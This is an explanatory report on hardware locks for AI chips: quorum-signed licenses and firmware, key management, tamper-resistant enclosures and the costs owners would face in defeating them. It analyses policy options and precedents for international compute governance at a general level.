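*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, online 2025) proposes the strictest version of shared control. The chips for a frontier training run would start working only after all the parties had cryptographically approved the workload, which Belfield describes as "akin to distributing a veto". This would also discourage smuggling, because a stolen chip would be useless without the approvals.

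The rule would be part of a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that met agreed safety standards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield identifies the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the places that dominate the supply chain for these chips.

Suppose these five held the keys. An American company that wanted to train a new model would ask each of them to approve the run. If four signed and the Netherlands refused, the chips would not start. But the five are not very independent. Belfield points out that the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defense, so Washington could put a lot of pressure on them to sign.

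Ansari found no prototype of such a system and lists questions that a designer would have to answer, including who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys, how much delay the approvals add and what happens if a signatory doesn't reply. The last question is especially difficult. Treating silence as a refusal would let one broken server block the run, but treating it as consent would let the company get around the signatory most likely to object by cutting them off.

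The designer would also have to decide whether a run needs new approval after a crash. Large runs crash often, and a company could lose days if five governments had to reply each time. The first approval could cover restarts of the same program until the approval expired, but then the key holders could not withdraw it early.

### Visibility without a veto

The states might settle for knowing about every run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a form of offline licensing that gives a verifier "visibility but not veto power". The company being checked would sign its own licenses, but only on a small set of chips that the verifier knows about:

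1. Every GPU stops unless it receives regular licenses.
2. Only a few of the company's chips can issue them.
3. The verifier monitors all communication with those few chips.
4. The company issues whatever licenses it wants, and the verifier sees each one.

A GPU that never requests a license soon stops working, whereas a GPU can stop sending attestation reports and keep running. If the AI company had hidden 500 more GPUs in another building, it would have to license them through the monitored chips or do without them.

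The states still couldn't refuse a license, so they would have to respond with sanctions or a court order. Rival governments may find this arrangement easier to accept than a foreign veto, since neither could switch off the other's computers. The company would worry that someone might sabotage the licensing chips and bring down its whole data center. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping backup chips in highly secure places.

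### The signature that can undo the others

A quorum over licenses is worth little if one company can still change the firmware that checks them. Say five states hold the license key under a three-of-five rule, and the check is in the GPU's firmware, which Nvidia alone signs. An owner can then get around the states as follows:

1. Somebody at Nvidia writes a new version without the check.
2. Nvidia signs it.
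3. The AI company installs it.
4. The GPU finds a valid signature and starts, without asking for a license.

Rollback protection doesn't help, because it blocks older versions and this one is newer. Nvidia might do this willingly or under orders from its government, or a thief might steal its signing key. If there is a 10% chance of any of these, the chance that somebody can defeat the lock is

1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.00856) = 0.108

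That is slightly worse than giving a single government the only key.

Petrie's security blocks avoid this problem because their public key is hardwired, but that also makes the holders harder to replace. With threshold signing, the current holders could create new shares of the same key for a new group. The old shares would still work together, though, so most of the former holders would have to destroy theirs, and nobody can prove that they have destroyed every copy.

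### Sharing the power to update

If the check has to be in firmware, the quorum should sign the firmware too. In Aarne and Petrie's basic plan, a small group of "approvers", probably major states, must all sign each update. The manufacturer puts the approvers' public keys in the guarantee processor during assembly, so an update signed only by the manufacturer would fail.

For chips that trust only the manufacturer, Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the power of approval to a verifier by revoking the manufacturer's key. It is unclear whether this would work on an H100, because Nvidia publishes little about how its security processors work.

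The approvers would also need to know what they were signing. Ideally, each would read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result matched the file they were asked to approve. These checks might still miss a subtle flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they recommend that experts from all sides review every design choice.

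If every approver must sign before a run starts, the most cautious state decides whether it goes ahead. Requiring unanimity for new restrictions instead lets the most relaxed state decide, because it can keep the old rule in place by refusing to sign.

Majority voting would avoid this, but it would let some states gang up on another. For instance, three of five could pass a rule that slows down the type of chip a fourth uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes to block a rule on their own. They put that number at n − k, which is one too low. If passing a rule takes three of five votes, a state with two votes leaves the others with the three they need. The state would need n − k + 1 votes, the same number as for blocking a license.

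Updates would also have to expire, so that owners couldn't stay on old rules. If the approvers failed to agree on the next version, every chip would lock down. A state that had secretly broken the lock on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

Aarne and Petrie would address this by letting a majority of the holders extend the life of the current version. In the example with five holders, an update that needed all five signatures would still have a 41% chance of finding at least one holder missing. But the chips would lock down only if fewer than three holders could sign an extension, and the chance of that is about 0.9%.

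An approver that could grant extensions alone might sign a strict new rule in public, then secretly extend the old version for its own data centers. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder. Each approver could also keep its key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the device's details to further research.

### Is a master switch too dangerous to build?

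Critics object that any such lock would let whoever controls it switch off a large part of the world's computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists ways to abuse this control, such as spying on legitimate research, holding back commercial competitors and denying computing power for political reasons. Ansari considers this political problem more serious than the technical ones, since many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them.

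Aarne and Petrie's main reply is to make it hard to refuse a license. If a chip can run with a license from any one of several major states, no state can disable it unless all the others also refuse to license it. They would also put the lock only on specialized AI chips, not personal devices, and might always let small clusters run anything.

Each of these protections weakens the lock. Under the any-one-signs rule, the AI company needs approval from only one friendly government, and the other states can't stop its training run. An exemption for small clusters weakens the lock less, because a few GPUs would take years to train a very large model. They could still run a dangerous model that somebody else had trained, so a system that also relied on the quorum to stop small-scale misuse would have to drop the exemption.

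Another option is to apply the same rules to every chip, so that a rule hurts the state that proposes it as well as its rivals. A license, by contrast, lets the authority single out one owner. But Petrie and colleagues concede that whoever writes the rules would still have great power over how people use the chips, at very little cost.

### Stolen and lost keys

A thief with the private key could issue unlimited licenses. Losing every copy of the key could be even worse for owners, because no chip could ever get another license. Petrie recommends a quorum to protect against theft and encrypted backups in several places to protect against loss.

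Backing up a key share makes it less likely to be lost but more likely to be stolen. Suppose each copy of a share has a 10% chance of being lost and a separate 10% chance of being stolen. With one copy per holder, a three-of-five quorum has about a 0.9% chance of losing the key and the same chance of having it stolen. If each holder keeps two copies, the chance of losing a given share falls to 1%, because both copies must be lost, but the chance of having it stolen rises to 19%, because a thief needs only one.

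| Copies of each share | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Two | 0.001% | 5% |

The second copy nearly eliminates the risk of loss but makes theft almost six times as likely. Petrie would protect the copies with strict physical security and hardware security modules, which sign messages without revealing the key. Owners would probably still want the backups, because a stolen key weakens the lock, but a lost one could make billions of dollars' worth of chips permanently unusable.

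### Would foreign buyers accept it?

China has already shown how a buyer might react. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the regulator asserted that the chip had a backdoor because it contained technology for tracking it and shutting it down remotely, and asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents.

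The regulator's statement, as quoted by TRT World (2025), also mentioned that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. Senator Cotton's bill had proposed such features that May. The timing was awkward for Nvidia because the Trump administration had let it resume H20 sales to China only about two weeks earlier (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*).

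Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Within a week, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued against proposals for controls that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent, and pointed out that hospitals use the chips in CT scanners and airports use them in radar systems.

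Reber also cited the Clipper Chip, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The US government proposed this encryption chip for telephones in 1993. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could listen in. Splitting the key did little to win over critics, because the same government would hold both halves. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking police access, and the government later abandoned the plan.

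Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, but its denial fits what outsiders know about how its GPUs start. The argument about secret controls applies less well to offline licensing, because buyers would know about it in advance. They still might not consent to it, and a mistake by the key holders would stop the hospital's rented H100s along with everybody else's.

The Chinese regulator objected to a switch that may never have existed, but a licensing lock would be real and publicly documented. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the researcher Lennart Heim's observation that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries.

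Giving buyers a share of the key might reassure some of them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. Agreeing on a share for China would be much harder. If all five holders had to sign, China could stop American training runs, which Washington would almost certainly reject. If only three had to sign and the other four holders were American allies, they could outvote China every time, and Beijing would have little reason to buy the chips. Belfield expects that an international AI agency would probably have to start without China. The quorum could then control the chips its members make and sell, but not the ones China makes for itself.

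## Would such a lock hold against an owner who has the chips?

Even a quorum that every state trusted could not stop a chip whose owner had disabled the lock. An owner is freer to attack the lock than a cloud company is to attack its tenants. A cloud company that wants the hospital's patient records has to attack while the records are in the GPU's memory, and could lose its business if anyone found out. The owner of a locked chip can take years. The AI company with 2,000 H100s could ruin 20 of them, worth $600,000 at $30,000 each, in a laboratory while learning to unlock the rest. Opening its own chips is also usually legal, unless a law or the sales contract forbids tampering with the lock.

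The owner does face one problem that a thief doesn't, which is the number of chips to modify. Petrie and Aarne point out that one compromised device may be enough to steal sensitive data, but avoiding a license requirement may mean modifying thousands or millions of them. The owner has to open every GPU they want to use, whereas a thief could take a whole model from one.

Nvidia did not design its current chips to withstand advanced physical attacks, and even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). A firmware lock would have the same limits. Petrie concedes that physical attacks could defeat the firmware design, but thinks they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

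### Seals and inspections

A tamper-evident device shows that somebody has opened it. This can be as simple as a seal on the server and a camera in the room, but it works only if an inspector comes to look. If an owner has altered m of its N GPUs and the inspector examines s of them at random, then approximately

chance of missing every altered GPU = (1 − m/N)ˢ

If the owner has altered 1,000 of its 10,000 GPUs, an inspector who examines 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing all the altered ones. If the owner has altered ten, the chance is 95%, and it could also report those ten as lost. Ten H100s are far too few to train a large model, so inspection is most likely to catch an owner who has altered enough GPUs to train one.

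An owner who no longer cares about getting caught can refuse to let the inspector in. The chip then has to protect itself.

### Chips that disable themselves

A tamper-responsive device wipes its keys or destroys the chip when it detects an intrusion. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure with a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Damage to the mesh changes its electrical properties. Sensors detect the change, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. The device could respond with a burst of excess voltage from a capacitor, and engineers could add this mechanism to existing designs. Chipmakers could also build thousands of tiny one-way switches into new designs, but not existing ones, to permanently disable the chip.

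Another option is to derive a secret key from the mesh, so that damaging the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery, but generating the key may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks. The chip must also depend on something that only this key can decrypt, such as its firmware. If one employee of the manufacturer leaked an unencrypted copy, owners might be able to use it on all their chips.

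The enclosure also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts for a single B200, without leaving a gap for tools. Repairs are difficult too, because the enclosure should stay sealed for security. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. An operator could seal in spare GPUs to replace the ones that fail, but an attacker would then get more GPUs from each successful break-in.

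False alarms would also be expensive. If they destroyed one GPU in a thousand each year, an owner of 100,000 H100s would lose 100 of them, worth $3 million.

Similar enclosures have protected small security processors for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four devices on sale had the top rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. They could not estimate the cost of defeating each additional device, which largely determines whether a lock would hold.

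### From one chip to 10,000

Petrie's goal for the security blocks is to stop an attacker from using 10,000 or more chips without approval, which is more modest than protecting every chip. The main attacker in this plan is a secret project with about $1 billion and expert engineers but no state behind it. A state that attacks its chips openly is a harder case. Ansari adds ordinary companies that want to avoid fees or reporting rules to the list of possible attackers.

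| Attacker | Resources | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding the rules | Software skills and a few trusted employees | Whistleblowers and fines |
| Covert $1 billion project | Hardware experts and commercial laboratory tools | Secrecy, and the work needed on each chip |
| State acting secretly | Perhaps hundreds of specialists, and possibly influence over the chip's design | Inspections and foreign intelligence |
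| State acting openly | Perhaps thousands of specialists and the best laboratories | Time, and the work needed on each chip |

With a billion dollars, the covert project could buy 10,000 H100s for $300 million and have $70,000 left to spend on unlocking each one. That is more than twice the price of the chip, so the project would pay it only if it couldn't buy unlocked chips.

Keeping the work secret may be harder. Baker and colleagues interviewed an academic who estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. The academic also said that the few groups that are very good at attacking hardware know one another. A project that tried to hire 20 such people might attract attention. But large groups can keep secrets for a while. Dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig diesel cars to pass emissions tests, and the company sold them for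 years before US regulators exposed the cheating in 2015.

The cost of an attack has two parts:

total cost = cost of finding a method + (number of chips × cost of applying it)

The table applies this to the main kinds of attack that Petrie lists. The costs are rough judgments.

| Kind of attack | Finding a method | Repeating it on another chip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the lock's logic or firmware | Varies widely | Almost free | Unlocks every chip with the flaw |
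| Fault attack, using voltage or lasers | Moderate | Takes work and often fails | Makes a security check give the wrong answer |
| Physical editing of the circuit | Expensive | Expensive | Unlocks one chip or ruins it |
| Extracting a stored secret | Expensive | Almost free if chips share the secret | Allows false approvals |
| Backdoor added in design or manufacture | Very expensive | Almost free | Affects a whole production run |

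With security blocks, a physical attack has to succeed thousands of times on each chip. If the owner must defeat n blocks and succeeds with each one with probability p, then

chance of ending up with a working chip = pⁿ

With 10,000 blocks in a GPU and a 99.9% success rate on each, the chance of succeeding on all of them is about 0.00005. An owner who tried this on 10,000 GPUs would probably ruin them all. If each GPU instead had a single firmware lock and the success rate were only 90%, the owner would keep about 9,000 working GPUs.

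The result is very sensitive to p. If p is 99.99%, the chance for 10,000 blocks rises to 37%, and the owner would keep 3,700 GPUs. Petrie would lower p by placing the security circuits right next to the ones they control, so that an edit risks damaging both. The features on advanced chips are also smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve.

The edits would also be slow. Even if each took only a minute, 10,000 edits would take a week per chip, and one machine would need about 190 years to edit 10,000 chips. A state with 200 machines could finish in a year if the edits worked.

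All this assumes that the blocks fail independently. If every block has the same logical mistake, 10,000 copies offer no more protection than one. This is why Petrie would mix several designs on each chip. The one without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits and asks for a random 50 of them with each license. After five years, an owner might have seen half of the secret and have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits. At one guess per second, trying every combination would take

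2²⁵ seconds ≈ 388 days

for a license that lasts a month.

Experts disagree about whether a state could defeat such locks on a large number of chips. Ansari thinks that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is "economically implausible" even for a state, and worries more about a backdoor planted during design or manufacture. Petrie and Aarne are less sure, because a state could set up a systematic process for disabling the protections. They say whether this is feasible depends on the success rate, the available equipment, and the time and cost per chip. No AI chip with such a lock exists, so nobody has published those figures for one.

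### Six challenges for secure hardware

Baker and colleagues reviewed the security of AI chips in their 2025 study of six layers of verification for international agreements. One layer relies on security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They found six challenges for the features in the chips:

| Challenge | Example or explanation |
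|---|---|
| Mixed track record | In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high certification |
| Weak security practices | Chip companies rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their products |
| Conflict with performance | Stronger security can slow a chip down or delay its release |
| Untrusted suppliers | A designer or manufacturer may add a hidden weakness |
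| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building and the network |
| Flaws that nobody can repair | Updates can fix some firmware but not the silicon |

Breaking the secure boot of an iPhone was common in the early and mid-2010s but has become much harder. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies.

The last challenge could be the most expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost

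4,000,000 × $30,000 = $120 billion

They chose 4 million because one study estimated that Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-center GPUs in 2023. But many of those were cheaper models. They also cite an estimate that about 500,000 H100s shipped that year, which would cost $15 billion to replace. A flaw in a later, more widely sold chip could cost far more.

They think it will likely remain possible to circumvent the chip features and the monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. They consider current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust. Whistleblower programs and interviews would need relatively little preparation, though it is unclear how well these methods would work.

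Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because their makers can put security ahead of speed and replace a faulty device without replacing the GPU. But someone would have to install them, possibly one for every chip.

Little money has gone into solving these problems. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in general in 2025. Chipmakers also spend their own money on security, but the dedicated funding is less than 2% of the budget of Petrie's covert attacker.

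### The mining limiter and game consoles

Companies have sold locked hardware to hostile owners before. In February 2021, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card that it had limited to about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for gamers. Within three weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test version of its driver that removed the limit.

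Nvidia began selling cards with a revised limiter that May. By August, mining software could recover about 70% of a card's full mining speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. The limiter stopped mattering that September, when Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need miners.

Game consoles refuse software that the manufacturer hasn't signed, and some of these locks have lasted much longer.

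| Lock | Released | How long it held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's first mining limiter | February 2021 | Less than 3 weeks | Nvidia's own driver removed it |
| Nvidia's revised limiter | May 2021 | About 1 year | Mining software restored full speed |
| Sony PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | About 4 years | A mistake in Sony's signatures exposed a private key |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | About 14 months | Researchers published a flaw in the permanent startup code |
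| Microsoft Xbox One | November 2013 | More than 10 years | Pirated games stayed off the console throughout that time |

The Switch is the closest precedent for an AI chip because its processor came from Nvidia. The flaw was in code that no update could change, so Nintendo could fix new consoles but not the millions it had already sold.

The Xbox One shows that a lock can last. Microsoft designed the console on the assumption that owners would attack the hardware. Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to try to break the lock.

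These comparisons can make a licensing lock look either weaker or stronger than it would be. The limiter had to recognize mining, whereas a licensing lock only has to count. Consoles are cheap and millions of people own one, so many more hobbyists can experiment on them than on a $30,000 GPU. However, an AI company can afford to spend far more on each device than a console owner can. A $500 modification would deter most people who want free games, but it would add less than 2% to the cost of an H100.

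Console hackers also tend to publish their work, so the dates in the table are known. A state that broke the lock on its AI chips would have good reason to keep that secret.

### What an imperfect lock could deter

A lock can be useful even if it can be broken. Petrie and Aarne argue that it only has to make breaking the rules more trouble than it is worth for most owners. Ansari sets a similar standard for companies and non-state groups, but would accept a lock that only leaves evidence when the attacker is a state. Nuclear inspectors similarly aim to detect violations and leave the response to governments.

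Suppose it costs $50 million to find a way around the lock and another $5,000 to apply it to each GPU. The AI company with 2,000 H100s would pay

($50,000,000 + 2,000 × $5,000) / 2,000 = $30,000 per GPU

which is as much as the GPUs cost. It would probably apply for licenses instead. An owner with 100,000 H100s would pay only $5,500 per GPU, so the same lock would deter it much less. A criminal group could also find the method once and sell it to many small owners.

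Inspections and penalties would also discourage a company from unlocking its chips. So would the risk of disclosure, because the company would have to trust everyone who worked on the unlocking to keep it secret.

Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made cheating harder even without perfect verification. The example is awkward because the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons program anyway, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. The treaty may have made that program harder to hide, but it didn't stop the program.

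### False confidence

Ansari warns that governance proposals which ignore attackers could create "a false sense of security" and delay better solutions. A licensing lock carries this risk partly because the authority can't tell from license requests whether a GPU is running. Suppose the states refuse to renew the AI company's licenses, and its 2,000 GPUs stop sending requests. The states may conclude that the GPUs have halted, but a GPU with a broken lock wouldn't send requests either, because it doesn't need a license. The states would need an inspection, power records or an informant to find out which had happened.

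The mistake would be worse if other countries had slowed their own AI development because they believed everyone else's chips were under control. They would fall behind the country that broke the agreement.

A lock could also help buyers get chips that export controls would otherwise deny them. Petrie suggests that governments might let manufacturers sell these buyers locked chips. A working lock would give the manufacturer more sales and the authority some control. But if the lock failed, the buyer would have thousands of unrestricted chips that it could not have bought legally without the lock.

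The states could reduce this risk by keeping the export controls until independent teams had spent serious time and money attacking the finished chips. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot programs, then having world-class teams, possibly from intelligence agencies, attack the chips before they are manufactured at scale. Finding a flaw at that stage could save the states from replacing millions of chips, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw for itself.
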